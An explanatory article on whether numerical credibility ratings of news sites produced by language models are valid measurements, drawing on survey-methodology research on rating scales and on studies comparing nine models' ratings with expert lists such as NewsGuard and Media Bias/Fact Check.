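# Are numerical credibility ratings from language models valid measurements?

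## What a credibility rating is and what makes a measurement valid

A credibility rating is a number for how much a news source, text or claim deserves to be believed. Journalists and fact-checkers have rated news websites for years, and researchers use their ratings to estimate how much unreliable material people read and share. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now rate almost any website in seconds, usually with a score from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Such a score may not measure credibility, and may instead mostly reflect how the question was worded. To tell which, we need to be clear about what credibility is and what it means to measure something.

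### From prompt to score

Yang and Menczer (2023, revised 2025) published their full procedure for nine models of the time in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. In one exchange, they used the system prompt (a standing instruction) to tell OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was an assistant for determining the credibility of websites. They then asked it to rate reuters.com, the Reuters news agency's site, from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high). The model was to return −1 if it had no knowledge of the site, and otherwise to give its best estimate with a short explanation. GPT-4o returned 1.0 and described Reuters as a well-established organization with a reputation for accurate and unbiased reporting. This rating would equal 100 on a scale from 0 to 100 if the model uses both scales the same way, which is not guaranteed.

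Elicitation is the name for the whole procedure that produces the number, and the researcher makes choices all the way along it:

- **What the model sees.** Yang and Menczer supplied only the domain name, so the rating draws on whatever the model retained from its training data. A search product would normally supply the page as well.
- **The wording.** They asked for "credibility" and left the word undefined.
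- **The scale.** They set its end points and the words attached to them, which together make up the scale anchors. They also offered −1 as a way out.
- **The answer format.** They required JSON, a text format that programs can read, and showed a sample record in which example.com had a rating of 0.5. The rating comes before the explanation in that record. Since a model writes from left to right, the explanation cannot have shaped the number, unless the model reasons before it answers. The 0.5 might also act as a hint, and they did not vary it.
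- **The sampling settings.** They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero.
- **Parsing.** A program extracted the number. Some answers from Meta's Llama models needed cleaning first, and the researchers reran failed queries until they had usable output.

All nine models recognized Reuters. Three rated it 1, two 0.95 and four 0.9, but their explanations were so similar that it is hard to say what the difference between 0.9 and 1 means. The site aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, but five models mistook it for the Animal Legal Defense Fund and rated it 0.8 or higher. One mistook it for a Lebanese-American federation and rated it 0.7, and the other three returned −1. Any parser would accept the six wrong answers, and the numbers alone don't distinguish them from ratings of a correctly identified site such as Reuters.

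### Source, claim and answer

Researchers have not agreed on what a credibility rating should measure. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, reviewed 175 papers and found no single accepted definition of credibility and no standard scale for it. They do maintain that credibility always belongs to a target, either a piece of content or the source that spreads it.

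A number from 0 to 100 can represent at least three different things: the credibility of a source, meaning how far it deserves belief in general; the probability that a particular claim is true; or the model's confidence in its own answer. Researchers call this last one verbalized confidence when the model states it in words or figures. For example, suppose a website sells fake cancer cures but also prints the correct time of tomorrow's sunrise. A sensible rater might give the website 5 and the sunrise claim 99, and be 95 percent sure of having judged the website correctly.

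These quantities also call for different tests. If a model assigns a probability of 80 percent to each of a thousand claims, about 800 of them should turn out true. Researchers call this match between stated probabilities and outcomes calibration, and they can check a model's confidence in its answers the same way, by counting how many were correct. A source rating of 80 doesn't mean that 80 percent of the outlet's articles are accurate, unless somebody defines it that way, so researchers usually compare it with other people's judgments of the same outlet. The rating also doesn't carry over to single articles, because low-quality sites often reprint accurate news agency stories. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter, notes the same limitation in the expert source ratings it uses.

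In practice, models confuse these quantities. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 gave an obscure domain, gooddaytemple.com, a low credibility rating, explaining that it could not determine the site's purpose or authorship. Such a lack of information should lower confidence and leave the credibility rating blank. The study's human raters also rated the site low, so any measure of agreement would count the model's answer as correct. Yang and Menczer's prompt includes a −1 option to separate lack of information from low credibility, but the aldf.com answers show that a model does not always use it.

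A stated rating can also differ from the weight a model gives a source when it answers questions. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts attributed to invented newspapers, government offices, social media users and private individuals, and measured how the attribution shifted the probability of each answer. They then asked the models directly which source was more credible. Across 195 comparisons, the direct question gave a stronger preference in the same direction 139 times, but a significant preference reversed in 38 cases. Using a stated rating to predict how a model will treat a source therefore requires separate evidence.

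### The human ratings used as a standard

The most widely used expert scores come from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news websites from 0 to 100. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria. A site gets either all or none of the points for each criterion.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish significant false or misleading content | 22 |
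| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

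A NewsGuard analyst drafts the assessment and asks the site for comment if it may fail a criterion. At least one senior editor and NewsGuard's co-chief executives then review the draft. NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable.

Sites with different faults can get the same NewsGuard score. A site that fails only the last four criteria, all of them about transparency, scores 75, and so does a site that fails only the criteria on correcting errors and separating news from opinion. NewsGuard acknowledges that pass-fail marking makes some scores less precise, and that a professional outlet that withholds bylines to protect its reporters will get 95 instead of 100. The choice of criteria can also be questioned. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) observed experts and ordinary readers as they judged news sites aloud, and identified eleven criteria they used. NewsGuard's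 list covered seven of them, more than any other list in the comparison.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a website that rates roughly 10,000 outlets. Its *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, calculates a factuality score from failed fact checks (40 percent), sourcing (25 percent), transparency (25 percent) and one-sidedness (10 percent). It scores credibility separately, out of ten points: up to four for factual reporting, up to three for lack of political bias, up to two for traffic and one for being at least ten years old, with deductions for some countries that lack press freedom. Six points or more count as high credibility. An old, popular, politically balanced site with only a "mixed" factual record would therefore get seven points and be rated highly credible. A model that rated the same site on accuracy alone would disagree with MBFC without being wrong.

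Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, pointing out that one owner, who is not a journalist, makes all final decisions. They also object that MBFC sorts its scores into bands of uneven width without explaining why, and that it withholds the underlying scores from users of its data. They found MBFC in 372 papers, none of which adequately described it as the opinions of one person. MBFC describes its ratings as structured human assessments and does not claim that they are scientifically conclusive. The complaint about bands matters most for anyone testing a language model, because a comparison with three or six labels cannot show whether a model's score of 70 should have been 85.

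*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including NewsGuard and MBFC. Every pair correlated positively, with Pearson coefficients from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none. The sets are not fully independent, since the Iffy index lists sites that MBFC rated low, but experts who apply different criteria still put outlets in a broadly similar order.

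Lin and colleagues then merged the ratings into one list of 11,520 domains. They filled in the many missing ratings with a statistical model, then used principal component analysis, which extracts the main pattern shared by several variables, to give each domain a single score from 0 to 1. Reuters scored 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and Natural News 0.00. The published version omits NewsGuard's scores because of its licence terms, but including them changed little. The team generated several filled-in versions and kept the one with the highest correlations between rating sets, so the correlations between the original ratings are better evidence of agreement than the merged list. Yang and Menczer used this list as their standard and found that the nine models' ratings agreed with it only moderately.

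Experts agree much less on how high a site's score should be than on how sites rank. On scales converted to run from 0 to 1, MBFC gives the site Common Dreams 0.75, and a panel of eight professional fact-checkers gives it 0.03. When Lin and colleagues applied the same cut-off of 0.60 to different sets of ratings, they classed 80 percent of the fact-checkers' sites as low quality, but only 29 percent of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, another rating company. Some of that gap comes from the choice of sites, since 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 were hyperpartisan or fake news outlets. But scores like those for Common Dreams show that the raters also use their scales differently.

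Studies that use the same scale can set different cutoffs. On NewsGuard's scale, *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* counts a site as unreliable below 60, whereas *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) uses "low-credibility" only for scores of 30 or lower. NewsGuard used to show a red mark for scores below 60 and a green one for scores of 60 or more, but it announced in *Note to Users* that it would display the score itself instead. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) support that change in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*. In *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, a Complexity Science Hub press release about their work, co-author Jana Lasser says that two-way labels can yield very different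 estimates of how common untrustworthy information is as the database changes over time.

### Reliability, validity and invariance

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Researchers can check a language model's reliability by running the same prompt again or by running a differently worded prompt with the same meaning. Psychologists call the first test-retest reliability and the second parallel-forms reliability. Rerunning the prompt is a weak test at temperature zero, because the model picks the most likely continuation at each step and will nearly always return the same number. Rewording the prompt is a stronger test.

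*From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists by Zhicheng Lin (2027), follows the modern testing standards and treats validity as an argument for a particular interpretation of a score, rather than a property of the instrument. A rating may be valid for comparing outlets but not for judging a single article. When researchers use a model to measure something outside it, Lin asks for accuracy against a criterion, robustness to changes of prompt and, where the output is a probability, calibration. They don't need to show that the model holds beliefs about an outlet such as Reuters.

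Lin also cites a stricter account, under which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. If Reuters began inventing its reports tomorrow, a model that sees only the domain name and whose training ended last year would still return 1.0. At best, such a rating measures an outlet's reputation at the time the training data was collected. For most well-known outlets, that reputation may be close enough to their current credibility.

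Unreliability puts a ceiling on validity, and classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, says where the ceiling lies. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E. Reliability R is then the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If the errors in two sets of ratings are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, the correlation one observes between the sets is

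r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂).

If the model's ratings have a reliability of 0.64 and the experts' ratings have a reliability of 0.81, the two sets would correlate at only √0.64 × √0.81 = 0.72 even if their true scores were perfectly correlated. A modest correlation with experts can therefore come from noise in either set of ratings as well as from bad judgment.

High reliability is weak evidence that a rating is valid. A program that rates each website by the number of letters in its address would give the same results every time, but they would have nothing to do with credibility. The reliability formula accounts only for random error, so an error that recurs every time becomes part of the "true" score. Agreement between models is also weak evidence, because models can share an error. All three Llama models gave aldf.com exactly 0.8, and all three misidentified the organization.

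A valid measurement also needs measurement invariance, which means that a score keeps its meaning when the conditions of measurement change. Formally, outlets with the same actual credibility should have the same distribution of scores under every prompt. A rewording breaks invariance if it raises all scores by ten points, compresses their range, or brings out a response style, which is a habit of using a scale in a certain way regardless of what is being rated. Small changes can be enough. Lin reports an experiment on moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's preferences. The dilemmas were not about news, so the result shows only that credibility researchers have to run this kind of test themselves.

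How much a failure of invariance matters depends on how the ratings will be used. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning, so a rating of 80 means more credible than 60 but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal distances represent equal differences in credibility, so the step from 20 to 40 matches the step from 60 to 80, and averages make sense. Numbering a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't make it an interval scale. It is doubtful that the human standards are interval scales either. On MBFC's factuality scale, where lower is better, "high" covers scores from 0.1 to 1.9 and "mostly factual" covers 2.0 to 4.4, so a researcher who codes the labels as evenly spaced numbers is making up the spacing.

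### Two prompts and three outlets

Suppose a model rates the same three outlets under two prompts that differ only in wording, and a news feed operator blocks any outlet rated below 55.

| | Prompt A | Decision | Prompt B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet 1 | 20 | block | 60 | show |
| Outlet 2 | 50 | block | 75 | show |
| Outlet 3 | 80 | show | 90 | show |

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the outlets, which is the same under both prompts, so the coefficient is 1. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of scores. It is also 1, because each score under Prompt B is exactly 50 plus half the score under Prompt A. A paper that reported either coefficient would seem to show that the wording makes no difference.

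The intraclass correlation (ICC) can tell another story. In its absolute-agreement form it falls when one rater, or here one prompt, scores higher throughout. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer it to Pearson's correlation for this reason, and give the formula for a single rating as

ICC(A,1) = (MS_I − MS_E) / [MS_I + (k − 1) MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E)],

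where n is the number of items (three outlets) and k the number of raters (two prompts). The MS terms are mean squares from an analysis of variance. MS_I reflects the differences between outlets, whose averages are 40, 62.5 and 85, and comes to 1012.5. MS_R reflects the difference between the prompts, which average 50 and 75, and comes to 937.5. MS_E is what remains, 112.5. The numerator is then 900 and the denominator 1012.5 + 112.5 + 550 = 1675, which gives an ICC of about 0.54.

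The ICC falls from 1 to 0.54 because Prompt B compresses a 60-point range into 30 points and gives higher ratings overall. Dropping the last term of the denominator removes the effect of the difference in level and gives 900/1125 = 0.80. The compressed range therefore accounts for the drop from 1 to 0.80, and the higher level accounts for the larger drop from 0.80 to 0.54. These values are only illustrative, since three outlets are too few for an estimate. An ICC also depends on the items being rated, and the same shift would lower it more if the outlets were nearly equal in credibility.

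The operator's rule blocks two of the three outlets when the ratings come from Prompt A's wording, and none when they come from Prompt B's. Averaging the two sets of ratings gives 40, 62.5 and 85, and the rule then blocks one outlet. Either prompt would work equally well if the operator only wanted to rank the outlets by credibility.

Because the relation between the prompts is exact here, the operator could repair the rule by converting the cut-off. A cut-off of 55 under Prompt A corresponds to 77.5 under Prompt B, and a cut-off of 55 under Prompt B corresponds to 10 under Prompt A. With real ratings the relation is rarely exact, and somebody has to estimate it from outlets rated under both prompts. After conversion, the rule would block the same outlets under either prompt, but not necessarily the right ones. To choose the right cut-off, the operator needs outlets whose credibility is known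 from another source, and must decide how bad an outlet has to be to justify blocking it.

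## How rating scales and response styles shape answers in people and in models

Pollsters faced the problem of the two prompts long before language models existed. In July 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life so far. Interviewers showed everyone a ladder with eleven steps, from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. For 480 people, picked at random, the steps had the numbers 0 to 10. For the other 552 they had the numbers −5 to +5. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales Numeric Values May Change the Meaning of Scale Labels*, published the answers:

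| Step chosen | Numbered 0 to 10 | Numbered −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the middle | 14% | 4% |
| The middle | 20% | 9% |
| Above the middle | 63% | 85% |
| Undecided | 3% | 2% |

In their main comparison, Schwarz and colleagues count the midpoint as part of the lower half of the scale. On that count, 34 percent of people chose an answer in the lower half when the scale had no negative numbers, compared with 13 percent when it did. After both scales were recoded to run from 0 to 10, the average answers were 6.4 and 7.3, respectively.

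The researchers considered two explanations. People may dislike giving themselves a negative mark, or they may use the numbers to work out what the labels mean. "Not at all successful" suggests a lack of notable successes when it appears next to a 0, but outright failure when it appears next to a −5. Somebody with no great successes or failures might therefore choose a low rating on the scale that starts at 0 and a middle rating on the scale that starts at −5.

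Two smaller experiments favour the explanation about meaning. In one, 101 students anonymously rated either themselves or their parents. If vanity were the cause, negative numbers should have raised the students' ratings of themselves more than their ratings of their parents, but Schwarz and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects. Average ratings of success rose from 5.96 to 7.38 for the students and from 7.04 to 8.13 for the parents. In the other experiment, 22 students read a stranger's answer to a question about satisfaction with their health. When the stranger had chosen 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, the students guessed an average of 1.0 visits to the doctor in the past month. When the stranger had chosen −4, the equivalent step on the other scale, they guessed 2.2. These students weren't rating anybody, so reluctance to pick a negative number can't explain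 their guesses. *The numeric values of rating scales* later replicated the original effect in a mail and telephone survey of 412 adults.

Credibility has the same ambiguity. A score of 0 could mean that a website gives no reason to believe it, or that it publishes fabrications. On a scale from −100 to 100, a rater might give an unknown site 0 and a fabricator −100, but on a scale from 0 to 100 both could get 0. This may partly explain why Llama 3.3 gave gooddaytemple.com a low rating when the model merely lacked information about the site. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) found that five language models' scores shifted when a scale gained negative numbers, though it tested toxicity, sentiment and political leaning, not credibility.

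### How many points people can use

A scale from 0 to 100 offers 101 possible answers, and psychologists have long argued about whether people can use so many. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Everyone answered the same five questions on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again. The table gives the results for five of the scales. Its last two columns show the respondents' own ratings of each scale, out of 100.

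| Points on the scale | Test-retest reliability | Correlation with overall rating | Easy to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 84 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74 | 79 |

In Preston and Colman's study, test-retest reliability peaked at 0.94 for scales with eight and nine points, and the drop to 0.90 for the 101-point scale was statistically significant. They checked validity by correlating scores on each scale with an overall rating, and these correlations did not differ significantly between scales. This check may have favoured the 101-point scale, because respondents also gave the overall rating from 0 to 100. Respondents wrote down a number on the 101-point scale but circled a printed one on the others, so the length of the scale may not be the only reason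 for its lower reliability.

Lozano and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated answers to 30 questions on scales with two to nine options. Reliability and validity both improved as they added options, but hardly at all beyond seven, and they concluded that the best number was between four and seven. This kind of simulation accounts for the information lost on a coarse scale but not for carelessness or boredom, so it cannot explain why Preston and Colman's respondents were less consistent on the longest scale. Together, the two studies suggest that people lose little by using a 101-point scale, but that it doesn't measure anything much more finely than a scale with about seven points.

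### Round numbers

One reason is that people use only a few of the 101 points. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) analysed answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans that asks for the percent chance of future events. Of about 56,000 responses to a question about the chance of living to 75 or beyond, 22 percent were exactly 50, another 20 percent were 0 or 100, and 39 percent were other multiples of ten. Only 1.4 percent were not multiples of five. Survey researchers call this clustering on a few values "heaping".

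Giustinelli and colleagues found that about half of respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the centre, and only about 5 percent did the opposite. Someone may well distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance, but few people bother to distinguish 51 from 53. The researchers therefore infer each person's rounding habits from all of that person's answers and replace each answer with a range. If somebody rounds to the nearest ten, a 60 could mean anything from 55 to 65, which on a credibility scale would include scores on both sides of NewsGuard's threshold of 60.

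People can give round numbers for reasons other than doubt. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, tested this with a German household survey in which people spread 100 percentage points over possible rates of inflation. In that survey, 92 percent of households used only multiples of five. Of those asked why they had rounded, 41 percent said the round figures were what they actually expected, 24 percent wanted to simplify, and only 14 percent said they were uncertain. Households that rounded more tended to have more uncertain forecasts, but those that said they rounded because they were uncertain had no more uncertain forecasts than the rest. The need to make the figures add up to 100 probably encouraged rounding too, since only 11 percent of households gave a multiple of five when they forecast inflation with a single number.

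A score of exactly 50 is especially hard to interpret. Giustinelli and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that people use it to mean "I have no idea". A credibility rating of 50 could mean that an outlet has a mixed record or that the rater doesn't know the outlet. Like people, language models favour round numbers, but the causes may differ.

### Detecting a response style

Ratings can depend on a person's response style as well as on the scale, so two people with the same opinion can give different numbers on the same scale. Acquiescence is a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Extreme responding is a habit of choosing the ends of a scale, and midpoint responding is a habit of choosing the middle.

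Reverse-worded items detect acquiescence. Suppose Anna and Ben judge an outlet on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Both give a 4 to the statement "This outlet gets its facts right." For the reversed statement, "This outlet gets its facts wrong", Ben gives a 2 and Anna gives another 4. If x is the answer to the original statement and y the answer to its reverse, a simple model splits them into an opinion t and a tendency to agree a:

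x = 3 + t + a and y = 3 − t + a,

so t = (x − y)/2 and a = (x + y)/2 − 3.

Ben scores +1 for opinion and 0 for tendency to agree, while Anna scores 0 for opinion and +1 for tendency to agree. Without the reversed statement, they would have appeared equally favourable to the outlet. Two answers are too few to show a habit, so researchers look for the same pattern across many pairs of statements.

The method could also work for credibility ratings. If a model rates an outlet 80 for credibility and 35 for unreliability, the two numbers add up to 115 instead of 100. Subtracting half the excess from each gives a credibility score of 72.5. But this correction assumes that unreliability is the exact opposite of credibility, and the experiments by Schwarz and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. For example, an unknown site might deserve a low score on both.

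Reverse-worded items are less useful against extreme responding. A person who answers 5 and 1 is perfectly consistent, and may have a strong opinion or a taste for the ends of the scale. Counting how often someone uses the ends across many unrelated questions helps to separate these possibilities. Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases that everybody rates along with the real one, allow a more direct correction. Suppose Anna and Ben rate a real outlet and three invented ones from 0 to 100:

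| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Invented outlet that fabricates stories | 10 | 50 |
| Invented outlet that is mostly accurate but rarely corrects errors | 50 | 75 |
| Invented outlet that checks its facts and corrects errors promptly | 90 | 95 |
| Real outlet | 70 | 70 |

Anna and Ben both rate the real outlet 70, but Anna ranks it above the mostly accurate outlet that rarely corrects errors, and Ben ranks it below. Ben gave the fabricator 50 and the mostly accurate outlet 75, so his 70 is four-fifths of the way between them. Anna gave those two outlets 10 and 50, so the same position on her scale is 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 42. This conversion assumes even spacing between the vignettes, so it is safer to use only the order.

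Vignettes also assume that raters understand the descriptions in the same way and that each rater applies the same standard to invented and real cases. The second assumption is doubtful when a model is given only the real outlet's name, since it would judge the invented outlets from text in the prompt and the real one from its training data. Vignettes also can't correct a model that misidentifies the source it is rating. The models that confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation with an animal rights group would still have done so.

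### The same habits in models

Psychologists and computer scientists have given language models many questionnaires written for people. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research, which measures the models themselves. In a credibility rating, the model is instead used to measure a news outlet. A personality questionnaire therefore provides no evidence about how well a model knows news outlets, but it can reveal a habit in how the model uses scales, which could affect its ratings of anything.

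*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models showed pervasive acquiescence on human personality inventories. People's answers to such inventories tend to form five groups, known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The models' answers did not form these groups, even though the scales had high internal consistency, meaning that answers to questions within a scale moved together.

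These two findings can both be true because a single broad tendency can make all the answers move together. If some models consistently describe themselves more favourably than others do, almost any set of favourable statements will look like a consistent scale. The same could happen if a researcher asked models to score outlets on each of NewsGuard's nine criteria. The nine scores might agree closely because each reflects a general impression of the outlet. In that case, their agreement would not be evidence that the model had assessed corrections, headlines or ownership separately.

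Contreras tested whether questionnaires fail on models because the questions are about human traits. He wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five stable groups, with internal consistency of at least 0.93 (the maximum is 1). Then 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average, whereas other language models' ratings of the behaviour correlated with the human ones at 0.51. The answer format also mattered a great deal. Agree-disagree statements and multiple-choice scenarios meant to capture the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

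The order of the options can change a model's answers. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. The models were acceptably consistent when the researchers rephrased the questions or changed the final punctuation. They were much less consistent when the options ran from "5: strongly agree" down to "1: strongly disagree" instead of the reverse, although every number kept its label. Jung and colleagues cite survey research in which this reversal made little or no difference to people's answers. The effect was especially large in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so it may be weaker in the stronger models that a product would use now.

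Models also tend to use less of the scale than people do. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models play particular Lithuanian employees and answer 68 questions about work, then compared the results with a survey of 263 real employees. A real employee's answers had an average standard deviation of 1.19, compared with 0.79 for a simulated employee's. Telling the models to avoid the bias didn't close the gap between the simulated and real data, and neither did showing them examples of real people's answers. If models compress credibility ratings in the same way, the ranking of outlets could stay the same while a fixed cut-off blocks the wrong number of them, as with Prompt B earlier. But playing a typical employee may encourage moderate answers, so the result doesn't show how much a model would compress ratings of outlets with very good or very bad reputations.

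### Checks borrowed from clinical tests

Clinical psychologists check how a patient has answered a personality test before they interpret the results. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts six of these checks, called validity indices, to language models. Cacioli gave 524 test items to 20 models and, after almost every answer, asked the model whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right.

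| Index | What it measures in a model |
|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers that the model keeps |
| K | Share of wrong answers that it bets on |
| F | Share of answers it withdraws on items where at least 85% of models keep theirs |
| Fp | Share of correct answers that it withdraws |
| RBS | Share of correct answers withdrawn minus share of wrong answers withdrawn |
| TRIN | Share of its more frequent choice, keeping or withdrawing |

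Cacioli classed a model's confidence as invalid if, for example, the model kept at least 95 percent of its wrong answers or withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones. Four of the 20 models failed: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B. Qwen 80B Think kept 97 percent of its wrong answers, so its decision to keep an answer gave almost no information about whether the answer was right. Among the other 16 models, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right was weak, averaging 0.18.

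DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, had a correlation of −0.80, so it withdrew mostly correct answers and kept mostly wrong ones. Cacioli treats this as an invalid profile, and nobody should take such choices at face value. But if reversed, they would predict correctness far better than any other model's choices in the study. A reversal that strong suggests the model may have misunderstood the two options.

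The indices can also fail to flag an uninformative model. Cacioli simulated one that kept 80 percent of its answers at random, and it passed the main screen. He therefore also checked whether each model's choices about which answers to keep tracked their correctness. A similar check on credibility ratings would require outlets of known quality. A researcher could then count how many fabricators a model rates above the cut-off and how many careful outlets it rates below it.

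### Which human explanations apply to models

Cacioli argues that the same statistics can detect distorted answers in people and in models, even though the causes differ. People may distort their answers to make a good impression or to fake an illness. He attributes distortion in models to training objectives, network design, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people prefer.

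Schwarz and colleagues' explanation for their ladder could apply fairly directly to a model. In the text that models learn from, a scale from −5 to +5 usually runs between opposites, and a 0 at the bottom of a scale usually means that something is absent. A model could learn these associations without inferring what a researcher wants to know.

Explanations based on effort are much harder to transfer to models. Preston and Colman use the limits of human short-term memory to explain why about seven categories are enough, and mention boredom as a possible source of inconsistent answers. A model doesn't get bored, and Contreras put every item in a new conversation, so earlier questions could not affect later ones. A model also doesn't round to save time, as some of the German households did. But it may have learned to round from people who round for that reason, since the percentages people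 write down are mostly round.

Wanting to make a good impression only partly explains models' answers. A model has no reputation to protect, but its developers may have trained it to describe itself as careful and helpful. Contreras suggests that this kind of training changes how models describe themselves without making their behaviour match. The explanation is less relevant when a model rates a news outlet, because the answer is not about the model. If people are as insensitive to reversing the options as Jung and colleagues report, explanations of human answers don't account for its effect on models, which more likely comes from how models process lists.

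The remedy depends on why the ratings shift. If a model treats 0 as "unknown" on one scale and "fabricated" on another, a prompt that defines the ends and middle of each scale should reduce the shift. If the model tends to pick certain numbers or positions in a list, clearer definitions won't help much, and the researcher will have to vary the format and measure how much the ratings change.

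## Nine models rate 7,523 news sites by name

A model that uses rating scales oddly may still distinguish careful news sites from dishonest ones. Testing this requires ratings of many real outlets and an outside standard to compare them with. Yang and Menczer tested ChatGPT this way in 2023, then extended the study to nine models.

### ChatGPT in 2023

In the first version, *Large language models can rate news outlet credibility* (2023), Yang and Menczer took the merged expert list of 11,520 domains by Lin and colleagues and kept the 7,523 that appeared in a ranking of the world's 5.5 million most popular websites. They gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, each domain name and asked for a rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if it lacked information about the site. This took about two hours and cost about $3. GPT-3.5 rated 7,282 sites and lacked enough information to rate the other 241,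 which were significantly less popular.

ChatGPT gave Reuters 0.9, Fox News 0.6 and Children's Health Defense, which it described as a source of vaccine misinformation, 0.2. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the merged expert list, 0.51 with NewsGuard's scores and 0.60 with MBFC's factuality ratings. It did about as well on French and German sites as on English ones, but worse on Italian ones, where the correlation with NewsGuard was 0.38.

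Yang and Menczer also tested whether the ratings could separate unreliable sites from the rest. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.89 against both NewsGuard and MBFC, which means ChatGPT will rate a randomly chosen reliable site higher than a randomly chosen unreliable one about 89 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

An AUC of 0.89 seems much better than a correlation of 0.54, but the two are compatible. Imagine a model that always rates reliable sites above unreliable ones, but orders the sites within each group at random. Its AUC would be a perfect 1. To find its rank correlation with experts, convert the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1, where their total variance is 1/12. If a share p of the sites is unreliable, the average ranks of the two groups are always 1/2 apart, so the difference between groups contributes a variance of p(1 − p)/4. Nothing else is common to the two orderings,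 and the correlation is therefore

ρ = [p(1 − p)/4] / (1/12) = 3p(1 − p).

If a fifth of the sites are unreliable, this gives a correlation of 0.48. A correlation near 0.5 can therefore come from a model that screens out bad sites well but can't rank the rest. For such a model, the difference between a 75 and an 85 wouldn't indicate a difference in credibility.

Screening also requires a cut-off, and ChatGPT's ratings worked best with one near 0.5, whereas NewsGuard's threshold is 60 out of 100. Yang and Menczer measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged sites that experts also consider unreliable) and recall (the share of unreliable sites that the model flags). ChatGPT's F1 score was 0.73 against NewsGuard and 0.63 against MBFC. If precision and recall were both 0.63, MBFC would rate 37 of every 100 sites that ChatGPT flagged as acceptable.

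Yang and Menczer concluded that language models could be an affordable but far from perfect reference for credibility ratings. They noted that they had tested only one model and one way of asking.

### Nine models in 2024

The later version of the study covers four models from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and o1-mini), two from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The label "Gemini 1.5 Pro" may be wrong, because Yang and Menczer give that model's technical name as "gemini-1.0-pro-001".

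Larger models more often returned −1, indicating insufficient information, for less popular sites. Yang and Menczer checked 200 cases by hand and found that smaller models made more errors. But even the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, was among those that misidentified aldf.com.

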